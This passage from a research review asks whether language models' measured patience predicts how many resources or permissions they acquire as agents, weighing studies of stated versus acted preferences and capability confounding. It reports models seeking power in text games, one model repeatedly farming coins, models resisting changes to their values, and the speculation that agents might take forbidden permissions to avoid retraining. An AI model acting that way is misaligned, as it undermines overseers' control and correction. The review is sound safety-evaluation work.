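The same models also answered questions from 15 standard or newly designed instruments, such as how to divide money with somebody else or how much to give up for an environmental benefit. In their answers, all three models gave the other person's money roughly as much weight as their own, but in all three games they gave the partner's money almost no weight. They also gave the environment substantially less weight in the games.

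Weak planning doesn't explain this gap. Abels and colleagues looked separately at the final round of each game, where nothing is left to plan for or discount. In that round, every model in every game still took more than its questionnaire preferences predicted.

This is strong evidence that the strength of a preference can differ between answers and actions. But forecasting which model will acquire the most requires only the models' ranking. If every model became more self-interested in the games by the same amount, the questionnaires would still rank them correctly, much as the Danish patience test ranked people usefully despite implausible discount rates. Three models are too few to tell whether the ranking carries over.

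A second part of the study is more informative about rankings. Abels and colleagues gave the models 24 different sets of instructions about what to value, such as only their own money or mostly the environment. They then checked whether preferences inferred from one game matched those inferred from another. For the weights on money and the environment, the games generally matched each other better than the questionnaires matched the games. For concern about the partner, the questionnaires often matched the games about as well as the games matched each other.

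Parameters fitted in one game also helped to predict choices in another without refitting. In most comparisons, they predicted the chosen action more accurately than an ideal planner given the agent's instructions. But the agents had the same written instructions in each game, so some of this consistency must come from the prompt. Models without such instructions might be less consistent. Even when agents were told to care only about the environment, an intended weight of 1, the inferred environmental weight averaged 0.985 in the threshold game but only 0.423 in the shared-stock game.

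The study compared social and environmental preferences. None of its 15 instruments measured time preference, and the discount factor came only from the games. The study therefore shows that a model's answers about sharing money can fail to predict its actions, but it leaves open whether the same is true of answers about waiting for money.

### How the question affects the link

Part of the gap may come from the way researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, twice for each of 24 models, once from the model's abstract comparisons of the values and once from its choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. When the researchers allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers to the abstract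 questions and left those answers out of the ranking, the correlations rose markedly, from about .2 to about .7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the dilemmas allowed the same two answers, many models mostly stopped picking a side, and the correlations fell to around zero or below.

The Kirby questionnaire also forces a choice. A model with no real preference about the timing of a payment must still pick an option 27 times, and the scorer will calculate a k from those picks. Allowing "no preference" might therefore make a patience score more informative. Predicting behaviour is harder, because an agent on a server can usually leave a spare permission alone without giving a reason, which resembles the condition in which the link disappeared.

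Specific questions work better than broad ones, at least when the model can still see its answers. Kocielnik and colleagues asked 11 models either about their intentions and attitudes towards a particular task or about their broad personality traits, and then gave them the task. Broad traits predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most .07 in the three tasks that tested deliberate behaviour. This helps to explain an earlier result by Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, who found that coherent personality profiles failed to predict what models did in behavioural tasks. The specific questions did much better, but often only when the questions and the task were in the same conversation:

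| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour between the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a majority) | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The last column largely explains the others. Models answered the questions about sycophancy fairly consistently, but their sycophantic behaviour changed completely once the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation, and no questionnaire can predict behaviour that doesn't repeat. Implicit bias repeated almost perfectly, and the answers did predict it, but in the wrong direction. The more strongly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more biased its responses were.

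Anyone who tests a model's patience before deploying it as an agent will almost certainly do so in a separate conversation. In that condition, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a positive link overall. Of the four tasks, risk-taking is probably the closest to patience, since economists measure both with choices between payments. Its correlation of .12 would be very hard to detect in a sample of a few dozen models.

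In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models how they weighed missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals in medical decisions, and compared the answers with the models' decisions. Each model had to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer, and was asked separately for the probability of illness. The researchers then calculated which penalties for the three outcomes would best explain the decisions. Depending on the model, these inferred penalties matched 61% to 82% of decisions, while the penalties that the model reported matched 24% to 60%. Random guessing among the three options would match about 33%.

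The comparison somewhat favours the inferred costs, because Yamin and colleagues estimated them from the same decisions they were tested against. Even so, the self-reports scored strikingly low. But preferences inferred from choices can also be unstable. When the researchers added a probability of illness to the prompt, even one the model had supplied earlier, the models deferred less and their inferred costs changed substantially. A discount rate inferred from an agent's actions might likewise change if the prompt mentioned how many steps were left.

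### Preferences that do carry over

Some preferences clearly do show up in behaviour. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their motivation for various tasks. In separate sessions, they chose between two of the tasks and carried out the one they picked. They tended to choose the task they had rated higher. When a model picked the same task both times it faced a pair, that task had scored 12 points higher on average than the other.

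In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let three Claude models move around a virtual building with four rooms. One room held letters about topics the model had said it would like to discuss. The others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and insulting criticism. With no incentives, Claude Sonnet 4 chose its preferred topics for 55% of the letters it read, and Claude Opus 4 also favoured them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose them 26% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance.

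Then the researchers paid the models to enter the rooms, offering 20 coins for the room of criticism and 2 for the rooms with preferred topics. Opus 4 still read slightly more letters on its preferred topics. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 switched to the criticism. Sonnet 3.7 also left and re-entered that room repeatedly, collecting an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes.

The experimenters had given the coins no use, so patience gives a model no reason to want them. A study that only counted coins would still have ranked Sonnet 3.7 as highly acquisitive. Tagliabue and Dung are reluctant to call collecting the coins misaligned, because nobody had told the models not to do it. Predictions of acquisition should allow for the possibility that a model may collect something just because the environment gives it out as a reward.

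*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also provides some evidence at the level of whole models, which is the level a screening test would need. The study inferred models' priorities among 16 values from their choices in dilemmas, some of which involve power-seeking. These priorities predicted risky choices in the dilemmas and harmful behaviour on HarmBench, a separate safety test. However, the priorities came from choices in detailed situations, not from answers to abstract questions, and making a choice in a written dilemma still differs from taking an action with tools.

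In each of the positive results, the model later chose between things of the kind it had already rated, whether donation recipients, tasks or topics. In the clearest negative results, the model was offered something it preferred as a prize for doing unrelated work well. Taking a permission is a choice that requires no extra effort, so patience might carry over into it even though preferences between prizes did not carry over in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment.

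The games count against this hopeful reading. The models' apparent concern for the other player nearly vanished, even though the games, like many of the questionnaires, involved choices about money. A patience test would involve a larger change of subject, from dollars in the questionnaire to the permissions the agent acquires.

### What follows for patience

If behaviour in one environment forecasts behaviour in another better than answers do, researchers should try measuring patience in action. They could have an agent play a game in which early sacrifices bring later gains, and estimate γ and ω from its moves. The job search that Cook and colleagues used could serve the same purpose. Researchers could then use the estimates to forecast how much the agent acquires in a sandbox it has not seen. The game would need more than five rounds, and payoffs that vary enough to distinguish impatience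 from a failure to look ahead.

No one has tested whether a model's time preference carries over from questions to action. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* uses the term "revealed time preference", but it infers this preference from isolated questions that offer a choice between sooner and later payments. The negative results for other preferences make a strong link less likely but don't rule it out, because time preference could behave more like honesty in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment than like sycophancy.

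If stated preferences do not carry over into action, a discount factor estimated from an agent's play should predict its resource acquisition better than k from a money questionnaire, and k should add little once that discount factor is known. Questions about the agent's own situation, such as whether it would give up its next ten steps of work for access that speeds up the following hundred, should predict acquisition better than the money questionnaire but worse than play. If the money questionnaire predicted acquisition as well as the other two measures, the no-carry-over view would be wrong about patience, regardless of the results for essays and donations.

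## The case that general capability explains both measures

General capability could make patient models gather more resources even if patience itself had no effect. Suppose 40 language models, ranging from small ones to the best available, take a patience test and a sandbox task, and the more patient models gather more resources. On the capability view, the better models both handle delayed rewards more consistently and act more effectively. An ordinary exam score might then predict acquisition just as well as the patience test.

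### How ability could lower a model's k

A model can get the most patient score on the Kirby questionnaire through arithmetic alone. Even the least generous items, such as 55 dollars in 117 days instead of 54 today, return about 5.8% a year, so a model that compares each offer with a savings account paying 4% will choose the later payment all 27 times. A weaker model that skips the calculation or gets it wrong will sometimes take the money now, so its measured discount rate, k, will be higher only because it is worse at arithmetic.

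Weaker models also tend to favour an answer because of its label. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues found that models without a clear preference often pick the same letter whatever the order of the options, and that larger models do this less. Offered 3,000 dollars or a car, GPT-4o always answered "A". It consistently chose the money when the sum was 10,000 dollars, and the car when it was 1,000. If a patience test always lists the sooner payment first, a small model that keeps answering "A" will look extremely impatient. Asking every question in both orders turns those answers into an even split, which at least shows that the model has no preference.

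Better forecasting could lower k too. In the model of noisy forecasting from *Myopia and Discounting*, by Gabaix and Laibson, a perfectly patient agent gives its estimate of a future event a weight of V / (V + Nt), where V is the variance of its prior expectations, N is the noise added per day and t is the delay in days. This equals 1 / (1 + (N/V)t), so N/V corresponds to k, and cutting N to a quarter cuts k to a quarter. An agent with a k of 0.012 per day would value 100 dollars in a year at about 19 dollars, while one with a k of 0.003 would value it at about 48. *Myopia and Discounting* therefore predicts that agents discount less if they are more intelligent or have more experience of the subject.

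Some models also seem to misunderstand instructions about time. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, most models kept discounting steeply even after the experimenters prompted them to take a future-oriented view, but DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini adjusted. Grok-3 Mini is a lightweight reasoning model, so the adjustment may depend on reasoning ability rather than size.

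An agent has no reason to acquire a resource unless it can see what the resource could lead to. Mazeika and colleagues tested something close to this with 20 short scenarios. In one, Bob can work hard for a promotion, with a 70% chance of getting it and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't work for it, the chances are 20% and 80%. The researchers checked whether the value a model placed on each starting point fitted the value it placed on the possible outcomes. The mismatch shrank as scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rose (r = −0.56). When they made the probabilities unrealistic, so that hard work reduced Bob's chances, the mismatch was much larger and no longer shrank as scores rose (r = 0.13). A model that is better at connecting actions to their realistic outcomes is probably also better at seeing how an administrator account could be useful.

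### Holding capability fixed

Statisticians call capability a confounder if it influences both patience and acquisition and so creates a correlation between them. They can estimate what would remain among models of equal capability with a partial correlation. Let P stand for patience, A for acquisition and C for capability. The formula is

partial r = (r_PA − r_PC × r_AC) / √[(1 − r_PC²)(1 − r_AC²)]

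Here r_PA is the ordinary correlation between patience and acquisition, r_PC is the correlation between patience and capability, and r_AC is the correlation between acquisition and capability. If capability were the only connection between patience and acquisition, r_PA would equal r_PC × r_AC.

In an invented example, patience and acquisition correlate at 0.5 across a set of models, and each correlates at 0.7 with capability. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 between them. The partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.5 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.02, so among equally capable models, the more patient ones would acquire hardly any more than the others.

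The calculation depends on measuring capability accurately. Suppose the researchers in the invented example use a capability test with a reliability of 0.7. The noise in the test would lower both correlations with capability from 0.7 to about 0.59, and the partial correlation would be 0.24. Patience would seem to have a modest effect of its own, but nearly all of that effect would come from capability that the test didn't measure. Using MMLU alone is risky for this reason, because the models that Mazeika and colleagues plotted already scored up to nearly 90%, which leaves little room to tell stronger models apart.

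Controlling for capability can also hide a real effect of patience. Perhaps a patient model sticks with long problems, becomes more capable as a result, and so does better on benchmarks and acquires more resources. Patience would then increase acquisition through capability, but the partial correlation could still be near zero, just as it could be if capability explained both measures. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to change a model's patience and measure whether it acquires more or fewer resources.

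### Discounting and power in the same research programme

Mazeika and colleagues studied both discounting and attitudes to power, mostly in the same list of 23 models. To measure discounting, they offered each model a choice between 1,000 dollars now and 500 to 30,000 dollars after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's choices to find the indifference point, the later sum that the model valued as much as 1,000 dollars now. These points give a discount curve, and the researchers tested how closely an exponential and a hyperbolic formula could match it.

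The main analysis excluded any model whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve. That is sensible for comparing formulas, but it would affect a later correlation between patience and resource acquisition. If the excluded models were mostly weak, the remaining models would be closer in ability, so differences in capability would be less able to create a false correlation.

Among the models kept in the analysis, the error of the hyperbolic formula fell as MMLU scores rose (r = −0.58), while the error of the exponential formula hardly changed (r = 0.09). Stronger models therefore discounted more regularly and more like humans. This supports the capability view's claim about consistency, but it doesn't fit the savings-account explanation very well, because a model that compared every offer with one fixed interest rate would discount exponentially.

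Mazeika and colleagues also infer that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the published comparison is of errors in fit, not of k, which sets how steeply a model discounts, so it doesn't establish that stronger models are more patient. A hyperbolic curve does give the inference some support. If two agents both halve the value of money a year away, a hyperbolic one still gives money five years away 17% of its value, and an exponential one only 3%. But the shape of the curve doesn't determine how steep it is. Two models with k of 0.01 and 1 per month could both match a hyperbola perfectly, yet the first would value 1,000 dollars in five years at 625 dollars and the second at 16 dollars.

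For the power measure, the researchers scored 500 outcomes, such as becoming the chief technology officer of Google, by how much power each would give an AI. They separated coercive power, which relies on physical force, from other kinds, then correlated the scores with how much each model valued the same outcomes. Most models had a moderate preference for non-coercive power, and its strength was almost unrelated to MMLU scores (r = 0.12). Preference for coercive power fell as MMLU scores rose (r = −0.64), although a few high-scoring models still favoured it.

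Neither the preprint nor the later conference paper relates a model's discounting to its attitude to power, in the main text or the appendices. The team released its code and data, so calculating the correlation, and the partial correlation controlling for MMLU, would probably take little new work. With at most 23 models, an ordinary correlation would need to exceed about 0.41 to be significant at the usual threshold. It would also relate the models' stated choices only to other stated choices, not to what the models do as agents.

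A collection of test questions that language models wrote in 2022 covered both patience and resource acquisition, with questions about short-sighted reward, wealth and power. Researchers still use the questions about short-sighted reward, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes a pair of instructions for them. One tells the model to answer as someone who wants immediate gratification, and the other as someone who values long-term benefits. A model that is good at following instructions could look impatient under the first and patient under the second. It would be easy to correlate models' answers about reward with their answers about wealth, but the correlation might partly reflect how well different models play an assigned role.

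### Capability and power in text games

The best evidence on whether general capability explains how many resources an agent acquires comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). *Safetywashing* examines whether popular safety tests measure safety or just track general ability. One of the tests was MACHIAVELLI, a set of choose-your-own-adventure text games that record how much power an agent seeks and how much harm it does.

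Ren and colleagues built a broader measure of capability than MMLU. They took scores from 12 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on the same scale. Then they found the single weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. For 26 chat models, this combination captured 71% of the variation in the scores. The largest Mixtral model scored 4.85 on it, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

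A higher MACHIAVELLI score meant safer play. Capability had a correlation of −0.46 with the power score, so more capable models tended to seek more power in the games. They also tended to commit more ethical violations (−0.53). But most differences in score between models were small. The sample was also only 26 models, so the correlation with the power score is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.7.

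Ren and colleagues call these correlations low because benchmarks of ability correlate with one another at 0.68 on average. That comparison is reasonable for showing that MACHIAVELLI is not just another test of ability, but a correlation of 0.46 is still large enough to confound the relationship between patience and power. Nobody seems to have published the correlation between capability and k. If it were as strong as the 0.58 correlation between MMLU and the hyperbolic fit, capability alone would produce a correlation between patience and power in the games of about 0.58 × 0.46, or 0.27. That is more than twice the correlation of roughly 0.1 between patience and wealth in the Danish study. The result is only a guide to the size of the problem, because the 0.58 is for the hyperbolic fit rather than k.

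Stronger models sought more power in the games but were more averse to coercive power when Mazeika and colleagues asked them about it, which complicates the capability view. The two studies define power differently, and gaining power often helps a player progress in an adventure game. Differences between how models answer and how they act may also explain some of the contrast. Whether stronger models acquire more or less seems to depend on what there is to acquire and whether the model is answering a question or playing a game.

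The models in the 2024 analysis are now old. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* includes a more recent comparison, from late 2025, which ranks leading models on capability and on a risk index that averages six tests, one of them MACHIAVELLI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on capability but ninth on safety, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came second on capability and first on safety. The newsletter gives neither separate MACHIAVELLI scores nor a correlation with capability, so it can't be used to update the figure of −0.46. But the two models were far apart on risk despite having nearly the same capability, which suggests that a good deal of the variation in risk isn't explained by capability. Differences in safety training are an obvious possible explanation.

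### When capability hides an effect of patience

Confounding can also hide an effect of patience. Stronger models may be better at recognising that a transfer of credits is against the rules, and their developers may have trained them more carefully to refuse it. Forbidden acquisition would then fall as capability rises. If patience also rises with capability, the more patient models in the sample will tend to acquire less by forbidden means, which could cancel out an effect of patience in the raw figures.

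In a second invented example, patience correlates with capability at 0.6, and forbidden acquisition correlates with capability at −0.5. The raw correlation between patience and forbidden acquisition is zero, so a researcher might well conclude that the two are unrelated. But if capability were the only link between them, the correlation would be −0.30. The partial correlation, controlling for capability, is 0.30 / √(0.64 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Among equally capable models, the more patient ones would acquire noticeably more forbidden resources.

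The fall in liking for coercive power is some evidence for this possibility, but Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models were less willing to accept changes to their own values (r = −0.64). More capable agents might therefore take forbidden permissions more often to protect themselves from retraining. Researchers should calculate a separate partial correlation for each type of acquisition, because capability could inflate the correlation for one type and mask it for another.

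The capability view predicts that the correlation should vanish among models of equal ability, but this is hard to test. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more alike as the models improve. If their patience converges too, equally strong models will have almost the same discount rate, k, and no correlation could show up even if patience strongly affected how many resources they acquire. The Kirby questionnaire would make this worse, because it can't rank very patient models. A missing correlation would support the capability view only if the matched models still differed clearly in patience.

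## Whether models have a stable level of patience to measure

A patience score can predict an agent's behaviour only if a model gets roughly the same score each time and different models get different scores. The patience-driven view depends on both conditions, because a model whose discount rate changes with the order of the options has no single level of patience that could drive its behaviour. Finding no correlation between patience scores and resource acquisition would support the other two views only if both conditions hold.

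### Interest rates that separate the models

The best evidence that both conditions hold comes from *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026). *EconEvals* asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between 100 dollars now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. At the one-year delay, the larger sum ranged from 101 to 120 dollars. Each model answered every question 20 times, with the order of the options reversed in half of the repetitions, and explained its choices.

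They then looked for the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices. A model that always waits a year for 106 dollars, but never for 105, has an implied rate between 5% and 6%. A second score measures how closely the choices follow that rate. It equals one minus the average gap between the model's choices and those of an agent that applies the rate perfectly. A model that chooses at random scores 0.5, as does one that always picks the first option.

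Fish and colleagues call this second number a reliability score, but it measures consistency within a single model, whereas reliability in the usual statistical sense concerns differences between models. If all 16 models applied a rate of 5% perfectly, each would have a consistency score of 1, but nobody could rank them by patience.

In fact, the implied rates ranged from 3.8% to 11.4%. Consistency ranged from 0.75 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.98 for GPT-5, and newer models tended to be more consistent. The table gives results for seven of the models:

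| Model | 1 month | 1 year | 5 years | All delays | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 0.84 |
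| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 0.80 |

A model's rate can change a lot with the delay, but the models mostly keep their order, which matters more for forecasting. Across all 16 models, the ranking at one month correlates at about 0.85 with the ranking at one year and about 0.72 with the ranking at five years. A patience score from one delay is therefore a fair guide to a model's relative patience at another, at least in this test.

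A small change in wording also had little effect on the scores. Fish and colleagues repeated part of the test with six models, giving the user one of 36 names in the prompt. Differences between models explained 97.9% of the variation in the scores, and the names explained almost none. However, that figure depends heavily on one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which accounts for nearly three-quarters of the variation among these six in the main test. Adding a user's name is also a much smaller change than moving from a questionnaire to a server.

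These results support the capability view less than one might expect. Eight of the models also took the study's benchmarks, which involve buying supplies, scheduling workers and setting prices. Their average scores on the hardest versions correlate at about +0.33 with their implied interest rates, so the better models were, if anything, slightly less patient. Eight models are far too few to establish a trend, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview again strongly affects the correlation. But it had the highest average score and nearly the highest rate, so at least one very capable model isn't especially patient.

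### The same score on the Kirby questionnaire

Early studies found that models were less patient than people. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) reported this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 simply preferred the earlier reward, while GPT-4 responded to the amounts but still discounted more steeply than people. Both models are now obsolete, and newer models usually look more patient than people on standard questionnaires.

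Rios-Sialer and colleagues obtained a discount rate, k, of 0.0016 per day for both Claude and Gemini on the Kirby questionnaire, compared with about 0.013 for people. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the same rate as Claude and Gemini. That rate was consistent with 93% of each model's answers.

The three models may differ in patience even though their scores are identical. The questionnaire has only nine levels of generosity, with three items at each, so a score of 0.0016 covers any k from about 0.0010 to 0.0025. A model at the low end of that range would value 100 dollars in a year at 73 dollars today, while a model at the high end would value it at 52.

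The level of the score is also hard to reconcile with the interest rates in *EconEvals*. A k of 0.0016 per day means that an agent requires a return of about 58% to wait a year, while most of the Claude and Gemini models in *EconEvals* required between 5% and 8%. The two studies may have used different versions of the models, and their questions certainly differed. The Kirby items involve smaller sums, and the models answered them directly instead of choosing for a user and explaining why. The same families of models look roughly ten times more patient in *EconEvals* than on the Kirby items. Measured patience could still predict resource acquisition if every model's score shifted by the same factor between tests, but nobody has given both tests to a large set of models to check.

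Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested two Qwen models with a method that gives a separate k for each Kirby item. They kept the item's sooner payment and delay fixed, raised or lowered the later payment until the model changed its answer, and calculated k from the payment at which it switched. Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025 on the ordinary questionnaire, but under this method its median k was 0.018 and its mean was 0.076. At a k of 0.0025, the model would value 100 dollars in a year at 52 dollars now, compared with 13 dollars at a k of 0.018. It therefore looks much more patient than the human benchmark on the questionnaire but less patient than the benchmark under the second method.

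Some items had no switching point, even when the later payment reached 20 times the sooner one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had opposite effects on the two models. For Qwen3-4B, it cut the number of items with a switching point from 26 to 10, because its reasoning kept favoring immediate access to the money. In one case the model chose 31 dollars today over 620 dollars in a week. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised the number from 8 to 12. Real heroin patients discount later payments more steeply than other people, but when Qwen3-8B was also told to answer as one, it chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 original items and wrote about self-control and recovery.

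The written reasoning didn't always match the choice. Playing the same patient, Qwen3-4B wrote reasons for taking 14 dollars today and then answered "later". On another item, it wrote nearly the same argument for taking the money now whether the later payment was 924 or 925 dollars, but it answered "now" at 924 and "later" at 925. If a model's answer can contradict the reasons it gave a few sentences earlier, it is hard to be confident that the answer will carry over to a different task.

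### Answers that no discount rate can explain

Besides poor scoring, another problem is that some sets of answers don't fit any discount rate. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave each of 30 models 960 prompts offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Most prompts stated a time horizon. If the money has to arrive within one, two or five years, only the earlier payment arrives in time, so a model that understands the question should choose it however patient it is.

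Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose the payment that would arrive in time on essentially all of these prompts. Qwen3-4B chose it on only 24%. A later version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose it on 50%, but only because it nearly always picked the option listed first.

The prompts without a deadline come closer to measuring patience. Here the best models differed from one another, but partly for the wrong reason:

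| Model | Chose the ten-year sum when it came second | Chose the ten-year sum when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |

Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose whichever option came second, although it looks moderately patient when averaged over both orders, having chosen to wait 55% of the time. No hyperbolic discount rate could produce its answers. The ten-year sum was 100,000, 300,000 or 500,000 dollars, in equal shares. An agent with any hyperbolic discount rate would wait for the 500,000 dollars, because that sum is 25 times the earlier payment and the delay is only 20 times as long. But when the ten-year option came first, Sonnet 4.6 chose to wait only 17% of the time, so it must have turned down at least half of the 500,000-dollar offers.

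Reversing the order in half of the questions, as Fish and colleagues did, cancels this bias in the average, but the model may still have no preference. Researchers would do better to report results for each order separately and drop models that give opposite answers when the order is reversed.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found a different irregularity in several smaller open-weight models. They varied both the delay and the premium, which is the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the sooner one, and fitted the probability of waiting as a function of both. For a hyperbolic agent choosing between money today and money later, the premium that makes the options equally good is k times the delay. On a graph of premium against delay, these indifference points form a rising line with slope k.

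For Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, the line sloped downwards, meaning the model required less compensation for a longer wait. Taken literally, this gives a negative k. Most of the other models also failed to show the expected pattern. Qwen3-8B was the clear exception, but switching reasoning on or off changed how much compensation it required. The Kirby scoring method would still return a positive k for a model with a downward slope, because it always picks the best match from a fixed scale of positive values. *Utility Engineering* avoided this problem by excluding models without consistent discount curves from its main analysis.

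Instructions can also change the scores. Of the 12 models in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini adjusted strongly when told to be future-oriented or present-oriented. These two also became less patient when the prompt described a national disaster, and more patient when it gave them the role of finance minister. GPT-4o even discounted more steeply when told to think of the future.

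A model that becomes patient on request is following instructions, as it should, so its score describes the model and its prompt together. Agents normally work under long instructions from the company that runs them, and a phrase such as "finish quickly" could affect an agent's choices more than the difference between two models' default scores. A pre-deployment test should therefore include the instructions the model will have as an agent.

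This test also can't distinguish between agents whose annual discount rates are below about 144%. Any such agent would switch to the later payment at the second question, where it can give up 19 cents in one week to get 20 cents in four. Every model in *EconEvals* would therefore get the same top score if it applied the rate that Fish and colleagues found.

### Patience inferred from a series of decisions

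Answers to isolated questions are easy to disturb, but decisions in an environment might be steadier. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) inferred discount factors from a simulated job search. The design builds on an economic model in which a worker receives one wage offer at a time and must accept it or keep looking. Waiting costs income now but may bring a better wage for every later period, so the lowest wage a worker accepts reveals the worker's discount factor, γ.

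In a simple version, offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, a job lasts for ever, and searching pays nothing. The lowest acceptable wage is then

100 × [1 − √(1 − γ²)] / γ

The lowest acceptable wage is about 27 for γ = 0.5, 63 for γ = 0.9 and 87 for γ = 0.99. Because it keeps rising as γ approaches 1, the search can tell very patient agents apart, unlike the Kirby questionnaire. The search also resembles buying a permission, since the agent gives up something now for a benefit in every later period.

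However, an agent that accepts 40 one time and refuses 60 another isn't applying a single γ. Cook and colleagues found that consistent preferences explained the models' decisions less well in the job search than in games about dividing money, and that the preferences inferred from the job search were more fragile. The job search also takes more planning than the Kirby questionnaire, because the agent has to work out what to expect from future offers. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from poor planning, in which case a γ estimated from the job search would partly measure capability.

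The largest set of runs comes from a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports 19,200 runs of the test with one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At each step, a message told the model how many minutes had passed, and the model replied that it would wait or eat. Eating earned one point, and waiting about 20 simulated minutes earned two.

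In 75.9% of runs, the agent waited until the end without eating the marshmallow. About half of the agents that gave in did so at the first step. The character assigned in the prompt had the most influence. In each minute, the odds of eating were 66 times higher for an agent playing a child than for one playing an adult. If an adult had a 0.1% chance of giving in at each of 20 steps, about 2% of adults would give in before the end, compared with about 72% of children. A craving for sweets also raised the odds greatly. When Manakina and colleagues removed both the age and the craving from the prompt, almost every agent waited.

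An ordinary discount rate can't account for these differences. To prefer one point now to two points in 20 minutes, a hyperbolic agent would need a discount rate (k) of more than 72 per day, nearly 300 times the impatient end of the Kirby scale. The agents that ate were probably acting out what the model had learned about children and people with cravings. When the model wasn't given a character, it almost always waited, so the test can reveal little about differences in patience. The test would also have to include many more models to show whether they differ.

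### What the score might measure

A person's measured discount rate describes, with some error, how that person values the future. A model's measured rate could come from at least three sources: its own preference, a guess about what people want, or an interest rate it applies because doing so is correct financial practice.

The models' explanations show this guess about people most clearly. In *EconEvals*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview once chose $100 now over $105 in a month. It wrote that the return was very high, but that for "most users" the extra $5 wouldn't be worth the trouble of waiting. The prompt had asked for this kind of judgment about the user. Such a model might be just as careful to leave a user's budget alone as to collect more of it, depending on what it predicted the user would want.

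The implied interest rates suggest that models draw on financial practice. Fourteen of the 16 models in *EconEvals* had implied rates between 3.8% and 7.5%, about what someone might expect to earn on savings or a cautious investment. Fish and colleagues also ran a version of the test that stated the user's interest rate. The 15 models tested chose correctly at least 94% of the time, so they knew how to apply a rate. But when *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* asked models to justify their answers, only Grok referred explicitly to an interest or discount rate. Gemini and Qwen models often declined to choose or said that they had no preferences.

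The three sources lead to different expectations about acquisition. If a model has its own preference for later rewards, it might collect resources in any task where they could be useful. If the score reflects the model's guess about people, it might predict how the model saves or spends for a particular user, but not what it does with permissions it doesn't need on a server. If the score comes from an interest rate, there is little reason to expect it to predict anything that doesn't involve money, except to the extent that both the score and the behavior depend on the model's general competence.

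Changing the question should make it possible to tell these explanations apart. A model that relies on an interest rate should become more willing to take the money now if the prompt says that savings accounts pay 10%. A model that guesses what people would choose should give different answers for a student in debt and a wealthy retiree. If neither change has any effect, and the model gives the same answers when it chooses for itself, it is more plausible that the model has a preference of its own. That outcome seems unlikely for most models, because their answers are sensitive to roles and wording.

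Choices made for a user may still be the right thing to measure. Agents usually manage a budget that belongs to the person or company they work for, so testing how a model chooses for a user may come closer to an agent's real situation than asking which payment the model would like to receive.

### Why a narrow spread is a problem

Even a stable and meaningful score is little use for forecasting if it hardly varies between models. At the implied rates in *EconEvals*, 100 dollars in a year is worth between about 89 and 96 dollars today. If the 16 models applied their different rates to the Kirby questionnaire, they would get only two different scores, because eight would wait on all 27 items and the other eight would wait on all but the three least generous.

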